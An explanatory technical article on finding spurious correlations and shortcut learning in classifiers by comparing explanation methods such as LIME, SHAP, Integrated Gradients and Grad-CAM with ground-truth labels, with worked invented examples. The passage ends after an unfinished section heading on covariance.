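# Finding spurious correlations in classifiers by comparing explanations with ground-truth labels

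## Spurious correlations, labels and explanation methods

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as chest X-rays into healthy and diseased, or film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. Most classifiers learn from examples, and they can learn to use any feature that separates the classes in those examples, even one with no stable link to the task, such as a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray. Researchers call the association between such a feature and the correct answer a spurious correlation, and the feature itself a shortcut once a trained model relies on it. One way to look for shortcuts is to use an explanation method to estimate which features a model used, then compare those estimates with the correct answers across many examples.

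Each training example pairs an input with a ground-truth label, the correct class, assigned independently of the model. The classifier computes a score for every class and predicts the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, often millions of them, to reduce the average error over the examples. That average doesn't depend on which parts of an image the model uses. If the snow behind a wolf is enough to classify the training photographs correctly, the model can learn to use the snow instead of the wolf's muzzle. It may even be more likely to use the snow, since *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes a "simplicity bias", a tendency of deep neural networks to favour cues that are easy to fit, such as background textures, colour casts and watermarks.

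### The wolf classifier

The snow example comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. They picked 20 photographs by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, then trained a logistic regression classifier on them, using features from an early layer of Google's Inception network. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" wherever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" elsewhere, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. They built in this fault deliberately to find out whether people would notice it.

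"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced the explanation method LIME, reports an experiment with 27 graduate students who had all taken a machine-learning course. The students saw ten predictions from a classifier that distinguishes wolves from huskies. Eight predictions were right, and the two mistakes were a wolf without snow and a husky with it. Ten students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue. After the students saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, three trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned the snow.

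LIME explains a classifier's output for one image at a time. It divides the image into patches of similar pixels, makes many copies with random patches blanked out, and runs the classifier on every copy. Then it fits a linear formula that predicts the classifier's output from which patches remain, giving more weight to copies close to the original. Each patch's score is its coefficient in the formula.

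The experiment was small and had no comparison group that looked twice without explanations, so a second look may account for part of the change. Also, 12 students had already noticed the snow from the photographs and the two errors.

Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, later raised a different doubt, about how LIME blanks out patches of a picture. LIME fills each patch with its mean colour, which for snow is off-white, so the altered picture still shows something like snow. They ran the husky photograph through another network, Inception v3, and blanked out everything except the patch that LIME ranked highest. The network gave "Eskimo dog" a probability of 77% with mean-colour filling and 9% with black filling, compared with 83% for the whole picture. This seems to be more of a problem for LIME than for the claim that the classifier relied on snow. Filling that still looks like snow should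 make LIME understate the influence of snow, and the 60 extra photographs showed the classifier's rule without LIME.

### Why test accuracy hides a shortcut

Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on a test set, which consists of labelled examples that they kept out of training. This lets them detect a model that has only memorised its training data. But if the test set comes from the same source as the training set, it contains the same spurious correlation, so a model that uses the correlation as a shortcut can still score well.

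Suppose that in a collection of photographs, 95% of wolves stand in snow and 95% of huskies do not. A classifier that responds only to snow will score 95% on a test set from that collection. All its errors fall on the conflicting examples, the labelled examples on which the shortcut points to the wrong class, and its accuracy on them is zero. Average accuracy weights each group's accuracy by the group's share of the data (here 0.95 × 100% + 0.05 × 0%), so a small group has little effect on it. If the classifier is used where snow is equally common under both animals, its accuracy drops to 50%. Some researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy over all combinations of class and shortcut feature. In this example it is zero even on the original test set, but calculating it requires someone to think of sorting the photographs by snow.

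Ribeiro and colleagues also measured the effect on data in which nobody had deliberately planted a correlation. They trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism in 20 Newsgroups, a widely used collection of online discussions, and it scored 94.0% on the test set. LIME highlighted words like "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belong to the atheism class. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier scored 57.3%. A version trained without many of these words scored lower on the original test set (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%). Choosing between the two by test accuracy would therefore have favored the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

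### What the explanation methods put out

LIME belongs to the largest family of explanation methods, feature attributions, which score each part of an input by its influence on the output. For an image, the scores form an attribution map, usually drawn as a heatmap. The definition of influence varies between methods, which matters when a map is used to look for a shortcut.

The simplest measure is the gradient, the rate at which a class score changes as a pixel changes. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) computes it for every pixel in a single backward pass through the network and maps its magnitude. The map shows which pixels need to change least to shift the score most. Making it requires a trained classifier and an image, but no outline of the object.

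A gradient can miss a feature that the model uses. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example with one variable: the output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and stays flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x alone raised the output. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline x′ (for images, often a black picture) to the actual input x:

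IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the rest, so x receives 2 × ½ = 1, the whole change in output. In general, the scores sum to F(x) − F(x′), and each score is the part of that difference attributed to its pixel. The scores depend on the choice of baseline. With a black baseline, xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0 for a pure black pixel, so a black tag on an X-ray would score zero however heavily the model relied on it.

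*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) describes Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), which divides the class score among the input pixels. LRP passes the score back through the network, splitting each neuron's share among the neurons that feed it in proportion to their contributions and keeping the total the same from layer to layer. Each pixel receives a positive score if it is evidence for the class and a negative score if it is evidence against it. Conserving the total does not guarantee a sensible map, and Bach and colleagues construct a rule that conserves it but gives every pixel the same sign. When the signs do work, they are useful, as in an example from Delzer and Bender, who trained a classifier on faces in which a bold watermark usually appeared with a smile. For one unsmiling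 face with a bold watermark, LRP marked the mouth as evidence for "not smiling" and the watermark as evidence against "not smiling".

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) produces a coarser map from the last convolutional layer of an image network, where units respond to things like object parts but still keep their position in the picture. It weights each of the layer's feature maps by the average gradient of the class score, adds the maps up and keeps the positive values. For the VGG network, this yields a 14 × 14 grid, which is stretched over the photograph. The map shows which regions support a given class, so in a picture of a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" highlights the cat.

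SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start with the model's average prediction, reveal the features of one input one at a time, and record how much the expected prediction changes at each step. These changes depend on the order in which the features are revealed, so they average over all orders. Each feature gets a signed score, and the scores sum to the difference between this prediction and the average one. Lundberg and Lee prove that, among additive scores, only these satisfy three properties they consider desirable.

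That proof doesn't make SHAP the only correct method. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients credits the first number with the entire output, while a Shapley calculation credits each number with half. They call the preference for either result somewhat subjective, and it's hard to see what would settle the question.

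Heatmaps are also poor at separating features that occupy the same pixels, such as the colour and the texture of a background. Concept-based explanations avoid this problem by measuring how much the output depends on a concept that a person has named. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes one such method, TCAV. The user collects example images of the concept, say stripes (30 can be enough), and some random images. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by their activations inside the network, and the direction perpendicular to its boundary represents the concept. The TCAV score is the share of a class's images whose class score rises when the activations move a little in that direction. It indicates whether stripes push images towards "zebra" across the class as a whole. Even a random set of images yields a direction, so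 Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random images, and discard concepts whose scores do not differ reliably from 0.5. The user has to think of the concept first, which is a serious limitation when nobody yet suspects a shortcut.

The last family of methods explains a prediction using the training data instead of the input's features. These methods rank training examples by how much the prediction would change if each example were removed or given more weight. The usual reference is Koh and Liang (2017), which Kim and colleagues cite for perturbing data points instead of features. If a classifier labels a husky in snow as a wolf, the top-ranked examples would ideally be photographs of wolves in snow, but a person still has to notice what those photographs have in common.

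### Three things called ground truth

The literature uses "ground truth" for three things. The most common is the class label, such as "husky" for a photograph of a husky. Anyone who trains a classifier in the usual way has class labels, because training requires them.

A group label records whether the photograph contains the suspected shortcut feature, here snow. Together with the class label, it sorts the photographs into wolves with snow, wolves without, huskies with and huskies without. (Delzer and Bender call the snow annotation a "confounder label" and use "group label" for the combination of class and snow.) Practitioners seldom have group labels, because somebody must first suspect snow and then check the images for it. Delzer and Bender found that needing group labels hinders many methods for correcting shortcuts, because manual annotation is often infeasible and an automatic substitute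 based on clustering attribution maps had trouble with complex features and very small groups.

People who evaluate explanation methods want a known correct explanation to compare against. Often they use an outline of the object. Selvaraju and colleagues, for instance, checked whether the hottest point of a heatmap lay on the object. Others use models whose important features they already know. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on transparent text classifiers limited to ten features per example, and it recovered more than 90% of those features. Researchers can also plant a shortcut by adding an artificial feature to the training data.

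An outline marks what a model should use, while a planted shortcut is meant to determine what it does use. These differ when the classifier is faulty. An accurate map of the wolf classifier would highlight the snow outside the animal's outline, and a score based on outlines would count that as a failure of the explanation. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that the outline is a doubtful standard even for a sound classifier, because context can be real evidence. In their example of a cabbage butterfly on a leaf, the leaf also receives some of the credit. A practitioner with an ordinary network may have outlines for some images, but almost never has independent knowledge of what the network uses.

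### What the label adds

In practice, the comparison has to start from class labels and explanations. An explanation alone shows at best what the model used. Explanation methods can raise false alarms, and a high score can fall on a suppressor, a feature unrelated to the label that the model uses to cancel noise in another feature. A heatmap over snow looks much the same whether the animal is a wolf or a husky. The label provides an outside standard, showing that the snow accompanied a wrong prediction for the husky.

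Selvaraju and colleagues report a case where both explanations and labels were necessary. They trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on 250 images of each from a search engine. It did well on validation images from the same source and scored 82% on a separate test. Grad-CAM maps fell on faces and hairstyles, which hinted at a problem, but a face might matter for many reasons. The labelled errors narrowed down the reasons, since the network was misclassifying several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the team added male nurses and female doctors, keeping the number of images per class the same, accuracy on a more balanced test set was 90%.

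A single map and a single error would have been weak evidence for that diagnosis. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, tested how well conclusions drawn from single explanations generalise in a classifier of film reviews. In one sentence, the word "memorable" had a SHAP score of 0.48, which suggests a rule that words at least as positive have scores at least as high. Across the data, that rule held 3.1% of the time. To make it 90% correct, Zhou and colleagues had to widen the range of scores to between −0.01 and 1, which made the rule almost uninformative.

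More examples help only if some of them are conflicting examples. Ribeiro's 20 training photographs included none, because all the wolves were pictured in snow and none of the huskies were. The labels on those photographs therefore could not have shown that relying on snow was a mistake.

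## How the comparison works, step by step

An analyst who wants to compare explanations with labels needs a trained classifier, an explanation method and some labelled examples that nobody used for training. Papers differ on the details, but the procedure comes down to six steps:

1. Run the classifier on the held-out examples and compute an explanation for each one.
2. Sort the examples by true label, then divide each class into correct predictions and errors.
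3. Within each class, compare the explanation scores in the errors with those in the correct predictions.
4. Look at the features whose scores differ most and name a candidate, such as a watermark.
5. Add the candidate to examples that lack it, or remove it from examples that have it, and see whether the predictions change.
6. Measure the effect again on fresh examples that played no part in finding the candidate.

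The examples should be held out from training, because a network may have memorised the training images that conflict with a shortcut and so make few mistakes on them. But held-out errors can be scarce. In *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020) studied a network's failures on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used the training images because ImageNet has about 1,300 per class, compared with only 50 validation images.

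As a formula, step 3 is a difference between two averages. Write aᵢⱼ for the explanation score of feature j in example i. For a class c,

Dⱼ(c) = (mean of aᵢⱼ over the errors on class c) − (mean of aᵢⱼ over the correct predictions on class c)

A large positive value means that feature j matters more when the classifier gets class c wrong. In photographs, j usually can't be a single pixel, since the same pixel may show a hoof in one picture and sky in the next. The analyst has to add up the scores over a region that has the same meaning in every picture, such as "the watermark" or "the background".

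The analyst also has to explain the same output for every picture. If the analyst explains whatever class the classifier predicted, a misclassified car gets a map of the "horse" score and a correctly classified car gets a map of the "car" score, and the maps may differ for that reason alone. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) recommend confirming that a model relies on a visible feature by taking inputs that contain the feature and explaining the score of the class that the feature goes with. For a watermark that mostly appears on pictures of horses, that means mapping the "horse" score even when the picture shows a car.

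Step 6 guards against chance differences between features. Someone who compares 2,000 features at the usual 5% significance level should expect about 100 significant differences by chance.

### An invented example

Suppose a classifier has to tell horses from cars, and a photo agency's watermark appears on 450 of the 500 horse photos and 50 of the 500 car photos in the held-out data. The numbers are made up.

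| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horses with watermark | 450 | 441 | 98% |
| Horses without watermark | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| Cars with watermark | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Cars without watermark | 450 | 441 | 98% |

The classifier gets 927 of the 1,000 images right (92.7% accuracy), but its worst-group accuracy is 40%. The analyst can't draw up this table yet without group labels, but does have heatmaps. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the heatmaps highlight the watermark in every image that has one.

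One possible comparison takes every image the classifier called "horse" and compares the wrong calls with the right ones. Of these 505 images, 466 show horses and 39 show cars. The heatmaps highlight a watermark in 30 of the 39 wrong calls (77%) and in 441 of the 466 correct calls (95%). Because the watermark is less common in the wrong calls, this comparison makes it seem that the watermark doesn't cause them.

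The classifier mistakes 60% of watermarked cars for horses, but only 2% of cars without watermarks. The comparison went wrong because all the errors in it are cars and all the correct predictions are horses. Watermarks are nine times as common on horses as on cars in this collection, regardless of what the classifier predicts, and that difference hides the one the analyst is looking for.

The next comparison uses only the true cars. The errors are the same 39 images, 30 of which have the watermark, but they are now compared with the 461 cars that the classifier got right. Only 20 of those have the watermark (4%). Among the true horses, the watermark is less common in the errors (9 of 34, or 26%) than in the correct predictions (441 of 466, or 95%). Both results fit a classifier that uses the watermark as evidence of a horse.

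A second invented classifier ignores watermarks and gets 90% of every group right. It calls 450 horses "horse", 405 of them with watermarks (90%), and 50 cars "horse", 5 of them with watermarks (10%). Among the images it calls "horse", the watermark is again rarer in the errors than in the correct predictions, by a wider margin than for the first classifier. Among true cars, it appears in 10% of both the errors and the correct predictions. Sorting by prediction therefore fails to show that the first classifier uses the watermark, while sorting by true label distinguishes it from the second.

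The odds ratio measures this by dividing the odds of an error on true cars with the watermark by the odds on true cars without it. It is (30/20) ÷ (9/441) = 73.5 for the first classifier and exactly 1 for the second.

So the comparison has to hold the true label fixed. This is easy to forget with real data, because it seems reasonable to ask what a classifier's false alarms have in common. Singla and colleagues looked at the images that a standard ResNet-50 network labeled "Rhodesian Ridgeback", a breed of dog. Overall, 20.9% of these predictions were wrong, compared with 31.8% of those where a feature that seems to respond to dog collars was weak. Missing collars were associated with errors, just as missing watermarks are among the "horse" predictions above, where 9 of 34 images without a watermark are wrong, compared with only 30 of 471 with one.

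The network may use collars as a shortcut, but the same numbers would appear if it ignored collars and the Ridgebacks in ImageNet wore them more often than the dogs it confuses with Ridgebacks. Singla and colleagues take the collar to be important for correct predictions, though they describe the link as correlational, not causal.

They ran their analysis, which automates the search for features that go with errors, on examples grouped by true label and again on examples grouped by prediction. Grouping by true label worked better. A single split on one feature isolated a substantial cluster of failures in 59.6% of the classes, compared with 21.1% when grouping by prediction. A cluster counted as substantial if it contained over 20% of the class's errors and had an error rate at least 10 percentage points above the class average.

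Even with the label held fixed, the comparison finds only a correlation, and someone has to judge what kind of feature is involved. Among true purses, the network's error rate rose from 30.9% to 41.8% when a feature that seems to respond to buckles was weak. Purses do have buckles, so Singla and colleagues count this as an overemphasised feature rather than a spurious correlation. In the horse and car data, the watermarked cars might all come from an agency that photographs cars in meadows, so the grass could be causing the errors instead of the watermark. A good heatmap would help distinguish the two, and step 5 would help more.

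### When no examples conflict

Suppose the data is changed so that every horse has the watermark and no car does. The classifier now gets 490 of 500 horses and 490 of 500 cars right, for an accuracy of 98%. Within each class, the watermark is equally common in correctly classified and misclassified images, at 100% for horses and 0% for cars. A classifier that looked only at the watermark and one that looked only at the animal could both produce these counts.

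Their heatmaps might differ, and an analyst who saw a watermark highlighted in many horse images would have good reason to worry. But that reason would be the analyst's own knowledge that watermarks aren't part of horses, and the labels would add nothing, as in Ribeiro's example of wolves and huskies. Relying on such knowledge is fairly safe with watermarks but much riskier with a faint texture on an X-ray, where the analyst may not know whether the texture belongs to the disease.

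The remedy is to find conflicting examples elsewhere or to make some by pasting the watermark onto cars. Adebayo and colleagues define a measure for this, the spurious score. Take a feature c, the class j that it goes with, and inputs x that don't contain c and that the model assigns to some class other than j. The score is the probability that adding c switches the prediction to j:

SC(c, j) = P[ f(x + c) = j | f(x) ≠ j ]

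Here f(x) is the predicted class and x + c is the input with the feature added. In the first version of the horse and car data, the inputs are the 466 plain images that the classifier labels "car", of which 441 are cars and 25 are horses. If pasting in the watermark changed the label to "horse" for 280 of them, the score would be 280/466, or 0.60.

Adebayo and colleagues needed models that were clearly faulty to test explanation methods on. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a background blur to the training images of one class, and called a model "spurious" if its score for one of these features was above 0.85. A "normal" model had to score below 0.1 for all three features and every class. The invented classifier falls between the two, so they would not have used it, even though it gets most watermarked cars wrong. Their cut-offs are for picking clear test cases, so a score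 below 0.1 does not mean that a classifier is safe to use.

The spurious score tests the model directly, without using an explanation. This makes it a useful check on what a heatmap suggests, but the analyst must already have a feature in mind to add. Pasting anything into a photograph may also disturb the network, so the analyst should paste in a meaningless patch of the same size for comparison. Full intervention studies take more precautions.

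### Explaining the gap between two classes

So far the labels have served to sort the examples. They can also go into a single explanation.

An ordinary attribution map for a misclassified car explains one number, the "horse" score. But the classifier chose "horse" because that score was higher than the "car" score. Something that raised both scores equally can't be the reason for the mistake, however brightly it shows up on the map. So it makes sense to explain the gap between the score of the wrongly predicted class, w, and the score of the true class, t:

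d(x) = s_w(x) − s_t(x)

For many methods this takes almost no extra work. An attribution rule φ is linear if the map of a sum of two functions is the sum of their maps, and multiplying a function by a constant multiplies its map by the same constant. It follows that

φ(s_w − s_t) = φ(s_w) − φ(s_t)

and the analyst can make a map for each class and subtract one from the other. Plain gradients are linear, since the derivative of a difference is the difference of the derivatives. Integrated Gradients is linear if both maps use the same baseline, and so are Shapley values, which are averages of changes in the output. Here is an invented watermarked car, standing on grass, that the classifier calls a horse:

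| Part of the image | Map for "horse" | Map for "car" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Grass | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Wheels | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 1 |

On the "horse" map, the grass looks nearly as suspicious as the watermark. The grass disappears in the difference map, leaving the watermark as the feature that outweighs the wheels.

The subtraction has to use the raw maps. Grad-CAM normally discards negative values, which would turn the −1 for the wheels into 0 and shrink their difference from −2 to −1. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge, 2025) omits that step for this reason. Rescaling each map to run from 0 to 1, as plotting software often does, is just as harmful because it makes weak maps look as strong as strong ones.

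In *Divisive Decisions*, Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) subtract the unscaled maps and test the resulting difference maps on networks they deliberately trained to give misleading maps. In chest X-rays and face images, the maps for the true class highlighted the edges of the image, as intended, while the difference maps highlighted the chest or the area around the eyes. This is encouraging, but it rests on a few example images, and a network does not always use the regions that look plausible to a person.

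With more than two classes, the analyst has to choose which class to compare with. In *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*, Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020) phrase the question as "Why P, rather than Q?". In their example, a map for "spoonbill" covers the bird's body, and a map for "spoonbill rather than flamingo" highlights the neck. The choice of Q usually makes little difference when the classes are very different from P. For a photograph of a bull mastiff, they found that most of the 999 possible contrasts gave much the same map, since the dog's face distinguishes it from both a golf ball and a minibus. Contrasts with similar breeds gave more specific maps. To explain an error, the analyst uses the true label as Q.

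Another option is to compare a class with all its rivals at once. Eriksson and colleagues reproduced a method by Wang and Wang that subtracts a weighted average of the other classes' maps:

φ_weighted = φ(s_t) − Σ αₖ φ(sₖ), where αₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σ exp(s_m)

Both sums run over every class except t, so strong rivals get most of the weight. For gradients, this is the same as explaining the probability of class t instead of its raw score. Networks turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, p_t = exp(s_t) / Σ exp(s_m), where the sum now covers all classes, and differentiating it gives

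∇p_t = p_t(1 − p_t) × [∇s_t − Σ αₖ ∇sₖ]

The part in square brackets is the weighted contrast, and the factor in front only changes the brightness of the map. With two classes, the single rival has weight 1, so the formula reduces to the plain difference.

Does any of this matter in practice? It would matter little if ordinary maps already looked different for different classes. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, checked whether they do. For each image they made one map for the network's most likely class and one for its second choice, and measured how much the top 5% of pixels overlapped. A method passed if the median overlap was reliably below 50%, which is a lenient standard. They tested five methods from the Grad-CAM family on four convolutional networks:

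| Network | Methods that passed | Methods that failed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Score-CAM | Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM, LayerCAM |
| VGG-19 | Grad-CAM++ | Grad-CAM, Ablation-CAM, LayerCAM, Score-CAM |
| ConvNeXt-Large | Grad-CAM++, LayerCAM, Score-CAM | Grad-CAM, Ablation-CAM |
| DenseNet-201 | all five | none |

Even the clean result for DenseNet-201 depended on which layer the maps came from. When they came from the normalisation layer after the last convolutional layer, instead of the convolutional layer itself, only Score-CAM still passed.

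Williamson and colleagues conclude that many widely used methods give nearly identical maps regardless of class. Their test supports a somewhat weaker claim, since a method can fail it with an overlap of 55%. Overlap also isn't always a fault, because if the top two classes are both terriers, most of the evidence for each is in the same patch of fur. They kept only images that the networks had classified correctly, whereas an analyst looking for shortcuts cares most about the misclassified ones. Still, Grad-CAM is one of the most popular methods and it failed on three of the four networks, so a single Grad-CAM map is weak evidence about why one class scored higher than another.

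Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025), in *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability*, make a similar complaint that ordinary maps often highlight the same regions whether the prediction is right or wrong. For a misclassified image of a bird or dog, they edit the network's internal features. They replace the feature that contributes most with a similar one from a correctly classified image, and repeat until the prediction becomes correct. The replaced features serve as the explanation. This is a kind of intervention, though the edited mixture of features may not correspond to any possible photograph.

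CASE, the method that Williamson and colleagues propose, takes the gradient for one class and removes the part that lies along the average gradient of the three classes most often confused with it. CASE passed their test on all four networks, but this is less impressive because the method is designed to make the maps differ. When they blanked out the top 5% of pixels on VGG-19, the network's confidence fell by 13 percentage points with CASE and 15 with LayerCAM, so the more distinctive pixels that CASE picked out did not have more influence on the network.

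CASE could also fail badly with only two classes. If everything that raises the "horse" score lowers the "car" score by the same amount, the two gradients lie along the same line and CASE removes everything, including the watermark. Plain subtraction would instead double the watermark's score. Williamson and colleagues found no such vanishing maps among the 4,774 they checked, but their networks had 100 or 1,000 classes.

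Eriksson and colleagues offer better evidence that contrast helps, because they measured its effect on the network. They used bird photographs for which the network gave its second-ranked species a probability above 10%. Ordinary maps for the top two species looked much alike, while the weighted maps were almost complementary. They then blurred everything except the regions that supported the second-ranked species. That species' share of the top two's combined probability rose from 29% to 46% when the regions came from ordinary Grad-CAM, and to 76% when they came from the weighted version. The weighted maps were therefore considerably better at finding what favoured one species over the other.

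The same idea applies to language models, which choose each word or word fragment (a token) from a large vocabulary. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected failures by small open models on four standard benchmarks. For each failure, they looked for the first token that made the answer go wrong and an alternative that would have corrected it. They then used a variant of LRP to estimate how much each word of the prompt contributed to the difference between the two tokens' scores. In one case, a user had asked for a travel itinerary without commas. The smallest model wrote a comma anyway, and the word "commas" in the instruction had not counted against that choice, as it did in a larger model.

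On the benchmarks for following instructions, acting as an agent and writing code, these maps showed a recognisable reason for most of the failures that Tan and colleagues analysed, but many of the mathematics failures stayed unexplained. People judged which reasons were recognisable by reading the maps. In a stricter test, masking about two of the top-scoring tokens was enough, on average, to turn the model away from its error. The main obstacle came before the maps, in finding a clean pair of tokens for each failure. Tan and colleagues found one for only 17% to 41% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, because benchmarks give the right final answer but seldom the token that should have come next. This step is much easier for an image classifier, since the label gives the class the model should have predicted.

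### Explaining the loss

The label can also enter through the loss, which training minimizes. For a classifier, the usual loss is L = −log p_t, where p_t is the probability the model gives the true class. L is close to zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one. An analyst can treat L as the output and attribute it to the input features. A positive score then means the feature made this prediction worse, and a negative score means it helped.

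For gradients, this turns out to be the weighted contrast again. Differentiating the loss gives

∇L = −(1 − p_t) × [∇s_t − Σ αₖ ∇sₖ]

which is the earlier map with its sign reversed, multiplied by how far the model was from certainty about the right answer. Badly misclassified examples therefore count for most. Prabhushankar and colleagues build their contrastive maps in a similar way, from the loss that the network would have if Q were the correct class.

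Shapley values can also explain the loss, in which case the label affects the scores. If the watermark in the horse and car example is the last feature revealed, the probability of "car" for a watermarked car falls from 0.8 to 0.2. The loss rises from 0.22 to 1.61, so the watermark adds 1.39. For a watermarked horse, the probability of "horse" rises from 0.8 to 0.98, and the watermark lowers the loss by 0.20. The watermark raises the probability of "horse" in both images, so its score in an explanation of the "horse" output would be positive for both. Its loss scores have opposite signs because only one of the images shows a horse.

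Averaging over both classes can hide this harm. With 450 watermarked horses at −0.20 and 50 watermarked cars at +1.39, the mean is about −0.04. The watermark helps slightly on these data overall, which is why the classifier learned it. The analyst sees the harm only by looking at the cars separately.

In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) applied loss attribution to a model that predicts how long a hospital procedure will take. Their method, TreeExplainer, computes exact Shapley values for models built from decision trees, which are common in medicine and finance. The data covered 147,000 procedures and 2,185 features. They trained the model on the first year of data and ran it on the next three to simulate use in a hospital. The model predicts a duration, so the loss was the squared error and the ground truth was the time the patient actually spent in the room.

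About two-thirds of the way through the data, they swapped the codes for operating rooms 6 and 13 to imitate a common kind of software bug. The codes are inputs to the model, so the ground-truth durations stayed the same. The model's overall error didn't reveal the swap, because few procedures use those rooms, but the loss score for "room 6" jumped from negative to positive when the swap occurred. Monitoring the inputs alone could easily miss such a bug, since swapping the codes of two equally busy rooms leaves the number of procedures recorded for each unchanged.

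The team had planted that fault and knew where to look, but the plots also revealed two unplanned problems. In one case, the loss score for general anaesthesia spiked shortly after the simulated deployment began. The team traced the spike to a broken link in one hospital's record system, which had left the anaesthesia field blank for some patients.

The other problem developed slowly and involved a feature that recorded whether a patient was having an ablation for atrial fibrillation, a procedure that treats an irregular heartbeat by scarring tissue in the heart. At first the feature lowered the loss, but it became less useful over the three years, and by the end it was making predictions worse. Lundberg and colleagues compared the ablations among the first 30,000 procedures of the deployment period with those among the last 60,000 and got a P-value of 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁹. They ran this test because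 the plot had already caught their attention, which normally makes a P-value weaker evidence, but multiplying it by the number of features, 2,185, would still leave it near 10⁻¹⁵.

Ablations had become shorter because the hospital had begun to use a catheter that freezes tissue instead of burning it, the burning catheters had improved, and specialised technologists had joined the staff. The model kept predicting the old durations. Unlike a watermark, the feature was always relevant, since the type of procedure affects how long it takes, but the size of its effect had changed. Loss attribution showed which feature was making the predictions worse and when this began, but the team had to go back to the hospital to learn why.

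TreeExplainer ordinarily follows the paths through each tree to estimate what the model would predict if some features were unknown. This doesn't work for explaining a loss, because the loss is a nonlinear function of the prediction. Lundberg and colleagues instead fill in the unknown features with values from other patients and treat them as independent of the known ones. But many features in hospital records depend on each other, so the calculation may pair a heart procedure with the diagnosis codes of someone who came in for a knee operation. The scores then depend partly on the model's predictions for patients who could not exist.

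## What theory says an importance score can show

A feature can get a high importance score without being associated with any of the classes, even when the explanation is accurate and the model is as good as it can be. This can happen when the feature is a suppressor, which helps the model only by cancelling noise in another feature.

### A feature that only cancels noise

Suppose a label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a model receives two measurements. The first is the label plus a disturbance s, and the second is the disturbance alone:

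x₁ = y + s
x₂ = s

Let s also be +1 or −1 by the toss of a coin, independently of y. There are four equally likely cases:

| y | s | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

x₁ determines the label when it is 2 or −2 but gives no information about it when it is 0, so the best classifier that uses only x₁ is right 75% of the time. A classifier that uses only x₂ can do no better than chance. A classifier that uses both can compute x₁ − x₂ = (y + s) − s = y, which is always right. The best linear model therefore gives x₁ a weight of 1 and x₂ a weight of −1, even though x₂, the suppressor, is independent of the label.

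Keeping only the top-ranked features doesn't solve the problem. If an instrument recorded the disturbance at a third of its size, so that x₂ = s/3, the best weight on x₂ would be −3, three times the magnitude of the weight on the feature that carries all the information.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example. A disease raises the level of a marker in the body. The normal level differs between the sexes, but the disease is equally common in both. A model that subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex will diagnose better than one that sees only the marker. A doctor who sees a high score on "sex" may wrongly conclude that the disease is more common in one sex. Images can contain suppressors too. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) points out that a network may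 use a watermark that overlaps an object to remove the watermark's effect on the object's pixels.

Most common explanation methods give suppressors a non-zero score. For a linear model, the gradient equals the weights, and LIME approximates them. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero multiplies each weight by the feature's value, and so does the usual form of SHAP in this example, because both features average zero. In the second row of the table, both methods therefore give x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 1, attributing the whole output to the feature that has no association with the label. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for a version with normally distributed noise and found non-zero scores on the suppressor for all these methods.

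Deletion tests don't detect the problem either. They remove the features an explanation ranks highly and measure how much the model's performance drops. Removing x₂ lowers accuracy from 100% to 75%, so an explanation that gives x₂ a high score passes.

### Covariance instead of weights

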